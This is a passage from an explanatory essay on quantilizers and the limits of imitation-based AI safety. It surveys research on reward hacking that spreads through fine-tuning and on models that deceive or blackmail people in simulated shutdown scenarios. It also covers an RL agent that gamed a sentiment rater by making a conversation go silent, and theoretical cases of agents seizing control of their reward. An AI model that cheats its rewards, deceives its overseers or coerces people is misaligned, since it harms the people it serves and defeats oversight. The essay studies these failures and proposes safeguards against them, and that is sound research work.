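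The habit can also carry over to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for studying how reward hacking emerges and generalises, measures cheating on two sets of programming problems outside the training tasks. Models cheated less on these problems as the penalty in the training reward increased. A forum post, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, uses tasks that state how the reward will be calculated, so a model can see what would raise its score. The post links its result to growing evidence that models which learn a narrow form of bad behaviour may behave badly more broadly.

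How far a habit of cheating spreads depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models were slow to learn to cheat unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. When the researchers instead trained models directly on examples of cheating, GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

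A model may learn to cheat without being rewarded for it. The AI developer Anthropic trained models on artificial documents written either for or against reward hacking, and this changed how often the models cheated. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers list this large amount of text on one subject as a key limitation. Still, the result suggests that how often a model cheats depends on the text about cheating it is trained on, and not just on what people do.

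None of these experiments involved a quantilizer, which leaves its base distribution unchanged. Even if a quantilizer copies a cheat on one task, its chance of cheating on an unrelated task is still at most 1/q times the base rate. Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) changes the base distribution, and it can do so for every task at once, with no cap on the size of the change. If a developer only uses best-of-n to choose among a model's answers, the model doesn't learn from the choice, so evidence that cheating spreads through training doesn't apply.

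But it does apply to quantilizers built the way Carey built them, by training a network on the top-scoring recordings. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, 63% of the top hundredth were cheats, so a developer who fine-tuned a language model on that group would be training it mostly on cheating. Carey's networks could only play one game each, so a bad habit could not spread to other tasks. A language model that learns from the best-scoring programmers also gives medical advice and answers emails, and the habit could spread to those tasks. Selecting among fresh samples avoids this risk, but the developer then has to draw many samples every time the system acts.

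### Threats and deception in the human record

In simulated scenarios, language models have also done worse things than cheat on a test, such as deceiving and blackmailing people, typically when their goals conflicted or someone threatened to shut them down. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that the models learned this behaviour from humans.

Sornette and colleagues start from what the training text contains. Laws, contracts, treaties and news reports record how people deal with one another, and much of this involves pressure. They borrow a scheme from the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorts relationships into sharing within a group, ranking by authority, equal exchange, and trade at a price. On their account, blackmail combines authority and trade, because the blackmailer has the power to dictate terms and sells silence. They place it on a continuum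 with ultimatums, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts from a monopolist, all of which appear in the record as fairly normal conduct.

Most human writing is cooperative, because most of life is stable and people expect to meet again. Models trained on it are therefore usually helpful. Training on human feedback strengthens this tendency, but Sornette and colleagues think it only changes the weight of the patterns in that writing, without removing any. When a model has a secret, a powerful opponent and no way out, coercive patterns become likely, as they often have for people in the same position.

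If this is right, it casts doubt on the first premise of the inheritance argument, that people rarely cause catastrophe. As with the poor trader and the billionaire, the low rate of blackmail in ordinary office work is a poor guide to the rate among people who are cornered and hold a secret. Selection could make the problem worse. Sornette and colleagues stress that coercion persists in human affairs partly because it works, so a score that measures only results would tend to rank it highly.

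Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and it doesn't rule out other explanations. Later training by reward may have taught the models to put their goals first, or the test scenarios may have steered them towards the dramatic choice. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how many people would turn to blackmail in the same position. If many would, the models are imitating people accurately, and people are a worse source of safety than they seem. If hardly anyone would, the models represent people inaccurately, and a quantilizer built on such a model would multiply a rate of harm that was already higher than the human rate.

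## When the human distribution is a learned model

The second premise of the inheritance argument is that the model of people is accurate. Accuracy matters most for acts that people almost never take, and the model has the least data about those. If the model gives a harmful act a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take that act one time in ten, even if no person ever would.

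### Where the spread comes from

Too much accuracy could also be a problem. In a forum discussion, someone pointed out to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that a very good predictor would be nearly certain of what a given person will do in a given situation. A quantilizer would then have almost nothing to choose from. A worse predictor would spread its probability over more actions, but the spread would come mostly from the algorithm rather than the person.

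Suppose a predictor gives a 99.9% chance that a trader will buy the index fund, and divides the other 0.1% among plans with higher scores. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer still buys the index fund 99% of the time. It does something else more than half the time only if the designers set q below 0.002, and most of its choices then come from the 0.1% that reflects the predictor's remaining uncertainty.

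Shah had no great answer, but suggested that people pass over many plans because they don't think of them, and seldom because they have considered them and found them bad. A predictor could recover some of these plans by varying the person's circumstances, for example by reordering the options, making the room slightly warmer, or having the person first think of some random words. Together, the resulting choices would form the base distribution.

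Some variations make decisions worse. If the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket, for example, the predictor shouldn't change the temperature. Shah thought the method would be fine in most cases, especially if designers could vary different things in different domains.

But the designers then decide part of what "human behaviour" means. Small changes to a cautious trader's circumstances may never lead the trader to a new idea. Larger ones, such as a bad night's sleep or a sudden debt, may produce plans that the trader would normally reject. The rate of harm in γ will therefore depend on how often the designers imagine the trader in debt. Evidence that people behave tolerably in ordinary circumstances doesn't show that they would do so in these imagined ones.

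Designers can get a wide spread more easily by predicting what an unspecified trader would do, as in the example with ten plans. The spread then comes from real differences between traders, but some of those traders are dishonest.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a clear case of spread that comes from the algorithm. They trained neural networks to imitate experts at tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robot hand. The spread of the networks' predictions collapsed to near zero in situations unlike the demonstrations, where uncertainty about the expert's actions should be higher, and it kept shrinking as training went on. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new situation with the recorded ones, correctly had a small spread near the demonstrations and a large one elsewhere.

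A quantilizer built on such a network could choose only among near-copies of a single guess, in the situations where that guess is least reliable. However, these networks used bell curves to predict physical movements, and a language model may well make the opposite error and spread its predictions too widely.

### Asking for a good and capable person

With a language model, designers can also shape the distribution by describing the person they want. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of requesting a good person, but that request may produce someone who only thinks they are good. If the plans are too ordinary, the designers can ask for a "good and extremely capable" person instead.

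Asking the model to imitate a highly capable person adds a risk even if that person means well, because an outstanding biologist might develop something useful that also makes engineered pandemics easier. The post treats this as a general problem with making people more capable. If the designers ask for more ability than anyone has ever had, the model has to invent the person, and the good record of real people is no longer evidence of how that person would behave.

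*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains how a language model could come to predict an AI that poses as a person. The paper treats the model as predicting the world as seen through the text that people collect from the internet. Given a prompt, the model infers what sort of world would have produced it, then continues the text accordingly. Take a prompt in which a researcher has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about the researcher, it may infer that they wanted to be near family, but if it has information that they grew up in the Bay Area, it may instead infer that there was an earthquake.

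Designers can therefore specify what the text looks like but not who really wrote it. In an invented example, AI systems write one in 10,000 of the research plans that appear under a human name. One in ten of the AI plans is brilliant, compared with one in 100,000 of the human ones. If the designers ask for a brilliant plan, an accurate predictor should give about even odds that an AI wrote it. As they ask for more impressive plans, it may become more likely that an AI wrote them, even if the predictor makes no mistakes.

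Hubinger and colleagues still think careful conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models. They hope designers can choose conditions that lead the model to predict text from human authors rather than from dangerous AIs.

Conditioning also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee. If a condition has probability c under the original model, imposing it can make an act up to 1/c times as common, just as quantilizing can make it up to 1/q times as common. Designers who ask for a one-in-1,000 person and then keep the top tenth of that person's plans could make an act up to 10,000 times as common. A condition such as "good" may make harmful acts rarer, but these limits don't guarantee it.

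### Why an imitator leaves room for acts nobody would take

Even if trustworthy people produced every example in the training data, the model would still have to guess what they would do in unfamiliar situations. Wyeth, who favours imitation as a route to safe AI, calls faithful imitation in new situations "kind of alignment-complete" in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, meaning that solving it would also solve alignment. In the discussion of *Alignment proposal*, Wyeth accepted that imitation learning wasn't yet faithful enough outside its training data to carry out the plan.

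Cohen and colleagues argue that more careful learning won't remove the problem, because a careful imitator should leave some probability on actions its demonstrators would never take. An optimiser can then seek out those actions.

Their argument starts from an asymmetry in training. Training penalises an imitator heavily for giving a low probability to something a person then does, but only lightly for giving a little probability to things the person never does. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to an act a person would never take. The KL divergence from the person to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that takes the act 1% of the time matches the model perfectly, yet its divergence from the person is infinite. An agent can therefore stay close to a good imitation without staying close to the person.

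The imitator has good reason to hedge in a new situation. For example, suppose a trader's account has never held more than a million dollars. The trader might be honest, or might be honest only until the account passes a billion dollars and then do whatever makes the most money. Both hypotheses fit the trader's record equally well. A sensible imitator gives the second less weight because it is more complicated, but can't rule it out from the record.

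Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every hypothesis that a program could express, and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let ξ be the imitator, h the history so far, U the agent's imperfect goal and E an event that has just happened for the first time. For any target v below the best achievable value of U, Theorem 1 shows that some policy π scores above v and satisfies

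KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) bits

where d is a constant, roughly the amount of code needed to search for a good policy. The last term is the information that the search needs to know when to stop.

To prove this, we can take any program that predicts the demonstrator and add an instruction to switch to the policy that scores above v once E has happened. The length of the extra code is at most the right-hand side, which we can call Δ, so the altered program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Because E had never happened before, the two programs have made identical predictions, and the data can't have favoured either. The same holds for every program the imitator considers, so after E at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on hypotheses in which the demonstrator pursues U. The agent can then adopt that policy while diverging from the imitator by at most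 Δ bits.

The agent incurs this divergence only once, however long it pursues U. Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits (693 nats), or about 125 characters of code. An agent allowed an average of 0.1 nats per token could build up that much unused allowance in about 7,000 tokens by imitating people until something new happens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence instead of the average per token.

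More training data barely helps, because the amount of data doesn't appear in the bound and matters only indirectly. As the record grows, the simplest events have already happened, so the next new event takes longer to describe, but the description lengthens extremely slowly. For example, the clock reaching its trillionth step is a new event, and "a trillion" is a short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of time. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

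The theorem shows that the limited optimiser can reach a high-scoring policy, which is alarming only if such policies are bad. Cohen and colleagues assume a setting where they are, such as one where an agent can permanently get the maximum reward only by seizing control of how people reward it. Pure imitation carries less of this risk, in line with Cohen and Hutter's case for its safety, because an imitator that doesn't select for anything will seldom take the actions it considers possible only because it is still uncertain what a person would do.

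### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model now well behind the leading ones. The model played a student in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Unmodified Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

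With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats. After that, silence was the obvious continuation even for the unmodified model, so staying silent used very few more. Ten nats were too few for the agent to change the spacing or reliably keep the student quiet, but it used nearly all of them trying, with moderate success.

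Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total divergence budget the same. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20, so the agent behaved at least as strangely with less divergence per token.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with less optimisation.

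| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model against 10-nat agent | Unmodified, 84.7% | Unmodified, 71.0% |
| Unmodified model against 20-nat agent | Unmodified, 88.7% | Unmodified, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats away from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of the model. But they didn't count silent teachers in the training text, so this is a guess. Web pages contain many broken transcripts and empty templates, and the model may have learned blank turns from them.

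The experiment also doesn't test one step of the theory, in which the agent's policy is simple because a short program can search for whatever scores highest. Silence is simple for a different reason, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't confirmed this part of the argument. They ran seven agents and discarded one of the four with a 10-nat budget because it hadn't learned to get much reward. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and consider both the model and the training too weak to show the full failure they predict.

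In the forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one participant compared the result to adversarial examples, images altered very slightly so that a program misclassifies them. In both cases an optimiser finds a change that is small by the chosen measure but has a large effect. The participant suggested measuring divergence at several scales, since a conversation full of blank turns might look normal token by token but strange in a summary. This seems worth trying, although the summariser would be another learned model that the agent could exploit.

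### An average limit and a limit on every act

A KL budget limits only the average log ratio between the agent's probabilities and the model's, so an agent can use most of the budget on a single act. Suppose the model gives some act a probability of one in a million. An agent with a budget of 10 nats can take that act about 76% of the time. A quantilizer's divergence is at most log(1/q), which equals 10 nats when q is about one in 22,000. At that q, it takes the same act at most 2.2% of the time.

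| Probability under the model | Most a 4.6-nat budget allows | Limit for q = 0.01, also 4.6 nats | Most a 10-nat budget allows | Limit for q = 1/22,000, also 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 38% | 1 in 10,000 | 76% | 1 in 45 |
| One in a billion | 25% | 1 in 10 million | 52% | 1 in 45,000 |
| One in a trillion | 18% | 1 in 10 billion | 39% | 1 in 45 million |

Making an act a million times rarer divides the maximum probability a quantilizer can give it by a million, but only about halves the maximum under a KL budget. For very rare acts, that maximum is roughly the budget divided by log(1/γ), which changes slowly as γ shrinks. An agent with a KL budget won't always give a rare act this much probability, but it will if the act scores far enough above everything else, as may happen when the proxy score is badly wrong.

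Some other measures of distance are worse still, including total variation distance, the most by which the probability of any event can change. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on this distance raises the probability only of actions it considers optimal, even if its model of people is perfect. With a limit of 5%, a trading agent could start a panic 5% of the time, even if no human trader ever would. By contrast, a KL budget and the 1/q limit both rule out any act that has zero probability under the model.

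Cohen's argument still applies to quantilizers, but with much less force. The first step applies in full, because a quantilizer's model of people also has to hedge in new situations. The second step, in which the optimiser exploits the hedge, is constrained by the 1/q limit. With Δ = 1,000 bits, as before, the theorem guarantees only that the reward-seeking policy has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. An agent with a large lifetime KL budget can still adopt that policy outright, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can multiply the policy's probability by at most 100.

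2^−Δ is only a minimum, and the true figure could be far higher. If the model assigns a one-in-10,000 chance to a trader with a billion dollars starting a panic, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could start one 1% of the time, compared with 57% for an agent with the same KL divergence. But if no real trader would ever start one, even the quantilizer's smaller risk comes entirely from the model's uncertainty. The designers can't estimate this risk from human records, and more records of ordinary trading may not reduce it.

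A very small q removes most of the advantage. In the silent teacher example, if the unmodified model produced one silent conversation in 22,000, a quantilizer over whole conversations with q = 1/22,000 could choose silence every time. With q = 0.01, it would do so less than 0.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues didn't run a quantilizer, so there is no direct comparison.

### Imitators that ask for help

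Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator. They summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator should give probability to an act only if it is sure the demonstrator might take it, and should ask for help when it is unsure.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the design. The imitator keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator. It weights models by how well they explain the record so far, and a model stays on the list if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it. These minimums add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator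 asks the demonstrator to act instead.

In this invented example, three models of a trader remain on the list.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a panic | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Hold cash | 60% | 49% | 37% | 48.7% | 37% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 23% |

An imitator that averaged the models would assign a panic a 1.3% probability, so an optimiser could find it. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero probability because one plausible model does.

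If the true model is on the list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. The same inequality makes the second premise hold again for quantilizers. If a quantilizer ranks asking for help below every other action and keeps the top q, it takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the imitator would, and therefore at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrator would.

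The true model stays on the list forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this lower bound is 99.9%. But the designers have to include the true model among the candidates, and they have to guess w to choose α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call including the true model infeasible in many settings, because no program matches a person exactly, and they have no general advice on guessing w.

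Their own demonstration is small. The imitator learns to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who quit if the choices don't match their tastes. It considers about half a million models of the human agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. That is 1.5% of the steps, or about 4% of the choices, since most steps don't require one. At one point the plausible models gave one choice for the second client probabilities between 11% and 44%. The true probability was 22%, and the imitator used 11%.

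The proof gives far weaker assurance than the demonstration. It limits the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over all time, so requests must become rarer but might never stop. For the travel agency, the limit is about 10⁵⁰, and it grows with the fourth power of 1/w when the designers set α in proportion to w.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post announcing the work, described a case that needs many requests for help. Suppose there are N models, only one of them true, and each false one would veto the right action on a different day. The models then disagree on each of N days about whether an action is catastrophic, so the imitator has to ask for help every day. The number of requests grows like 1/w, and for a realistic model of a person w may be unimaginably small. Cohen replied that this seemed preposterous in practice. Most wrong models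 would fail early and often, and each failure would eliminate a large share of them. The only wrong models left would be those that predict well until they have a chance to betray the user, so the number of requests should depend on their weight relative to the true model.

Another participant sketched a rule for cases with two possible actions and no randomness. If treacherous models have a total weight of at most ε and the true model has a weight of at least δ, the imitator needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.01%, that is about a hundred requests. The commenter accepted the calculation but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the rule useless. They also asked whether it is always safe to stop and wait, since many cautious systems might all stop at once.

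Nobody knows how to run the pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the list with several separately trained models, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss an important possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related method that runs on existing models. It picks one of k models at random, draws an answer from it, and computes the probability that each of the k models assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R answers in a row, it returns no answer. The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are or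 define "harmful".

R plays the same role here as 1/q in a quantilizer, but the method needs the models to agree. Their overlap is the average of the s lowest probabilities for each answer, added up over all answers. With R = 5, the method gives no answer 3% of the time if the overlap is 0.5, and 95% of the time if it is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues report that even harmless language models may overlap very little. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking failed draws and excluding models it identifies as unsafe for the task. Neither method helps if all the models share an error, which seems likely if they were all trained on the same records of people.

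In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that needs no list of models. It asks a mentor for help in situations unlike any it has seen, and assumes that what it has learned carries over to similar ones. They prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. The guaranteed limit on its average shortfall from the mentor shrinks slowly when situations have many features. With ten features, halving that limit takes about four million times as many steps.

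An agent that relies on a mentor may also be of limited use. One participant in the discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. The participant would happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues concede that they have no route to the best possible performance. They aim for results that are "decently superhuman" without being catastrophic.

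Their proposal also depends on the demonstrators' behaviour, which no improvement in the model can change. An agent with a KL limit relative to a faithful pessimistic imitator will never take an act that the demonstrators never attempt, but "never" has to be close to literal. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent can take an act every time if people take it once in 22,000 opportunities. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take such an act at most once in 220 opportunities, but it could still multiply the harm that some traders do, even with a perfectly accurate model of traders.

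## How much selection and repetition the guarantee can bear

How much a quantilizer multiplies the harm people do depends on how small q is and how many times the agent chooses. The last two premises of the inheritance argument are that a mild q is enough and that the agent chooses only once. Designers will struggle to keep to either premise if they want the agent to do something difficult.

### Success has to be much more common than catastrophe

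Suppose a share s of people's attempts at a task succeed, a share c end in catastrophe, and the proxy score ranks every success above every failure. For any q of at least s, the quantilizer then succeeds with probability s/q and causes a catastrophe with probability at most c/q. It succeeds half the time at q = 2s and every time at q = s. To succeed reliably, it needs q close to s, so the limit on the probability of catastrophe is about c/s. That limit is low only if people cause catastrophes much less often than they succeed. If the score ranks some failures above successes, q may have to be smaller still.

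The table compares a task that one person in 100 can do with one that one in a billion could do, or about eight people alive today. Selection is measured in bits, log₂(1/q), as before.

| | One in 100 | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| q needed for reliable success | 0.01 | 0.000000001 |
| Selection | 6.6 bits | 29.9 bits |
| Limit on catastrophe if people cause one in a million attempts | 1 in 10,000 | None |
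| Human rate needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 trillion |

Nobody could confirm a rate of one in 10 trillion from human records. If n attempts include no catastrophe, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. The designers would therefore need records of three million attempts at the easier task and 30 trillion at the harder one, all without a catastrophe. In both cases the records would include about 30,000 successes, because the limit depends only on the ratio of c to s. If nobody has ever done the task, there are no successes to check.

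If each attempt succeeds with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability c, an imitator that keeps trying until it succeeds makes 1/s attempts and causes c/s catastrophes on average, which equals the quantilizer's bound. But the quantilizer rejects the other attempts without carrying them out. This helps a great deal if most catastrophes come from bungled attempts with low scores, and not at all if they come from successful ones.

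In a 2023 forum question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Alex Altair suggested drawing from between the 90th and 99th percentiles to avoid the most extreme actions. In the trading example, leaving out the top 1% and keeping the rest of the top quarter removes the panic, and expected profit falls only from $29,600 to $27,100. One respondent accepted the idea for jobs such as stacking blocks, but not for curing cancer, because a designer can't ask for something unlikely and also restrict the agent to likely actions. For example, if only one person in 100 can do a task, cutting off the top 1% removes every success.

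Strong selection also takes a lot of computation. Finding an answer in the top q takes about 1/q draws, so the harder task would need a billion. Adam Jermyn argues in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that this is a lot of computation for so few bits of selection, and that developers would probably get more from a bigger model trained for longer. Designers also need to know roughly what s is before they can set q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* leaves open how an agent might adjust its own threshold as it gains experience.

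### Many mild choices can add up to an extreme one

Splitting a hard task into easy steps reduces the number of draws needed but not the total selection. Suppose the one-in-a-billion feat consists of nine steps, and one person in ten gets each step right, independently of the others. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose each step separately, using about 90 draws instead of a billion. Each step still contributes 3.3 bits of selection, which add up to the same 29.9, and the agent performs the whole sequence a billion times as often as people do.

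An agent that quantilizes each of n steps can make a sequence of actions up to 1/qⁿ times as common, because each step can contribute a factor of up to 1/q. With q = 0.1, quantilizing a whole ten-step plan multiplies expected harm by at most 10, but quantilizing the ten steps one at a time can multiply it by up to 10¹⁰.

For example, suppose a trader can corner the market in a metal by buying heavily ten days in a row. One trader in ten buys heavily on any given day, and the days are independent, so a trader corners the market in one ten-day period out of ten billion. If heavy buying always ranks in the top tenth for expected profit, an agent that quantilizes every morning will buy heavily every day and corner the market every time, while one that quantilizes over whole ten-day plans will corner it at most once in a billion periods.

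A chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is much rarer than a 99th-percentile policy, as the same answer to Altair also explains. If the actions' scores are independent and normally distributed, only about one policy in 10¹¹⁹ scores as high as that chain.

Selecting whole plans keeps the guarantee but gives up most of the benefit. Over 100 independent tasks, taking the top tenth of whole plans raises the average score per task by only 0.18 standard deviations, because even a very good plan has mediocre scores on many tasks. Taking the top tenth on each task separately raises it by 1.75. Selecting whole plans would match that only if q were about 10⁻⁶⁸.

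Taylor examined a case where repetition is much less dangerous, a series of independent games in which both the score and the hidden damage add up from game to game. An agent that quantilizes each game separately at q = 0.1 does at most ten times as much hidden damage as people do, however many games it plays. If people do $10,000 of damage per game, they do $100,000 over ten games, and the agent does at most $1 million.

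This assumption might suit a translator working through unrelated documents. It fails for the metal trader, because ten purchases together do a lot of harm even though each is harmless alone. The assumption also requires that one choice doesn't change the circumstances of the next. A trading agent that does well for a month has more money than most traders, so the rate at which those traders cause harm is no longer the right comparison.

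### Limiting time in each state

Kosoy extended Taylor's treatment to agents whose choices affect what happens next. She used a Markov decision process, in which the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine how likely each next state is. The agent knows these probabilities, the reward in each state, and a reference policy, such as what people would do. Each state also has a hidden penalty, which is never negative. The agent knows only that the reference policy incurs an average penalty of at most k. Rewards and penalties count for less the later they come.

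A policy is "quantilal" if it has the best guaranteed result, meaning its reward minus its penalty when the penalties are as bad as they can be within that limit. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s, counting later time for less, and let Z_σ(s) be the share that people spend there. Kosoy proves that the guaranteed result is

average reward − k × (the largest value of Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s) over all states)

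In the worst case, people's entire hidden cost comes from the state that the agent visits most disproportionately.

Suppose traders spend 0.1% of their time dominating a market, which earns 10 a day, and the rest in an ordinary position, which earns 1 a day, and that the agent can divide its time between the two as it likes. If people's hidden costs average 0.005 a day, each day of domination could cost up to 5, because domination might account for all of them. The agent is still guaranteed at least 5 a day net if it dominates the market permanently. If hidden costs average 0.02 a day, each day of domination could cost up to 20, and the agent gets its best guarantee by dominating only as often as people do.

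This deals with the case of the metal trader if the list of states distinguishes a cornered market from a normal one. People almost never corner a market, so an agent that spends much time in that state has a very large ratio, even if it got there through ten ordinary purchases.

Kosoy also proves that the agent can base its choice on the current state alone if the discount is geometric, meaning that each moment counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. Unlike a maximiser, it may have to randomise. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows how to find the policy with a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. The constraints make these shares add up to 1, keep them consistent with how the world moves between states, rule out states that people never visit,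 and penalise the agent for its largest ratio. Dividing each action's share by the total for its state gives the policy.

The running time grows only as a polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be huge. A portfolio with 30 possible holdings, each of which can be absent, small or large, has about 200 trillion states. The penalty must also depend only on the state, so it can't account for a fraud spread over a year of payments unless each state includes that year's history, which multiplies the number of states again. In the real world, nobody knows the transition probabilities in advance, or how often people visit the rare states that matter most. Kosoy planned to extend the method to unknown environments, where the agent would learn the reference policy from an adviser as it went along.

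### Quantilizers that redesign themselves

Abram Demski's recursive quantilizers repeat the selection on purpose. Designers fully trust neither the score nor the base distribution, and Demski wanted a system that could improve both. In the version from *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020), the agent selects among question-answering systems instead of actions. People supply an initial scoring method and a distribution of systems that they think is safe, and the agent quantilizes. It then draws two of the resulting systems independently, and asks one how to score question-answering systems and the other for a safe distribution to draw them from. Their answers become the score and the base distribution for the next round, and the process continues until another round would change nothing.

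No system in this arrangement evaluates itself. Human feedback always shapes the first round, so people can correct the process by giving more feedback. Systems in later rounds can interpret that feedback less literally.

By the end of the post, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. If a share c of the first distribution is catastrophic, one round can raise the risk to as much as c/q. If each further round draws from the previous round's output, the upper bound after n rounds is c/qⁿ. With c at one in a million and q = 0.1, that bound reaches 100% after six rounds. The random choice can also pick a poor scoring method, which will select a bad system. That system may then supply the next scoring method, and nothing in the process tends to correct the error.

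The risk could shrink instead of growing if each round gets better at recognising catastrophes. Demski suggested requiring every round to halve the risk, without working out in detail how the risks accumulate. If they add up, the total is at most twice the first round's risk, or one in 50,000 in this example. But only the earlier systems can estimate whether the risk has halved, so the first one must already be good at estimating risk, and a single bad estimate could ruin every later round.

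Demski's other doubt applies even to a single round. For each system with the intended values, there may be many with different but equally coherent values. Suppose one system in a million has the intended values and 20 in a million have disastrous ones. The designers need a q of about one in a million to find the system they want, so c/q, the bound on the chance of disaster, is 20, which rules nothing out. The disastrous systems fit people's feedback less well, so the score may still rank them lower. But the designers are then relying on the score for safety, and they chose a quantilizer because they didn't trust the score that far.

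In a comment on the post, Demski proposed starting with a reasonably good system and drawing only small variations on it. This requires catastrophic changes to be rare near a good system, but good systems don't have to be more common than bad ones overall. It is hard to decide which systems count as near. Two systems might give the same answers to every question but one, and on that question one of them might favour a successor with the opposite values. The designers could also compare the systems' successors, and the successors' successors, but each added generation makes sampling harder.

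Demski also suggested stopping as soon as a round can't improve on all the earlier ones, perhaps in several respects at once, such as the quality of the answers and the safety of the reasoning behind them. Each added requirement makes the process more likely to stop early, which is safer but leaves a less capable system.

One participant in the discussion saw no need for a method that works at every level of ability. They preferred an AI that has a list of approved situations, which people extend over time, and falls back on a safe routine in any other situation. If the list is too short, the designers find out because the AI can't do its job.

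A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* described a simpler kind of recursion, in which developers ask a model for the work of a fairly good biologist and train it further on its own output, so that what it produces as fairly good work improves over time. Selection still accumulates across rounds, so if each round keeps the top twentieth, three rounds select as strongly as a single draw with q = 1/8,000. Jermyn allowed that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI, but he found it "totally plausible" that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

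### Targeted impact and butterfly effects

Taylor suggests targeted impact as a way to get more out of selection without a matching rise in risk. As MIRI describes it, the designers name a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have a low impact, without requiring a low impact overall. Jermyn couldn't see where the improvement came from, because the condition at the end of Taylor's section on targeted impact looked identical to the one for ordinary quantilizers and so seemed to lead to the same algorithm.

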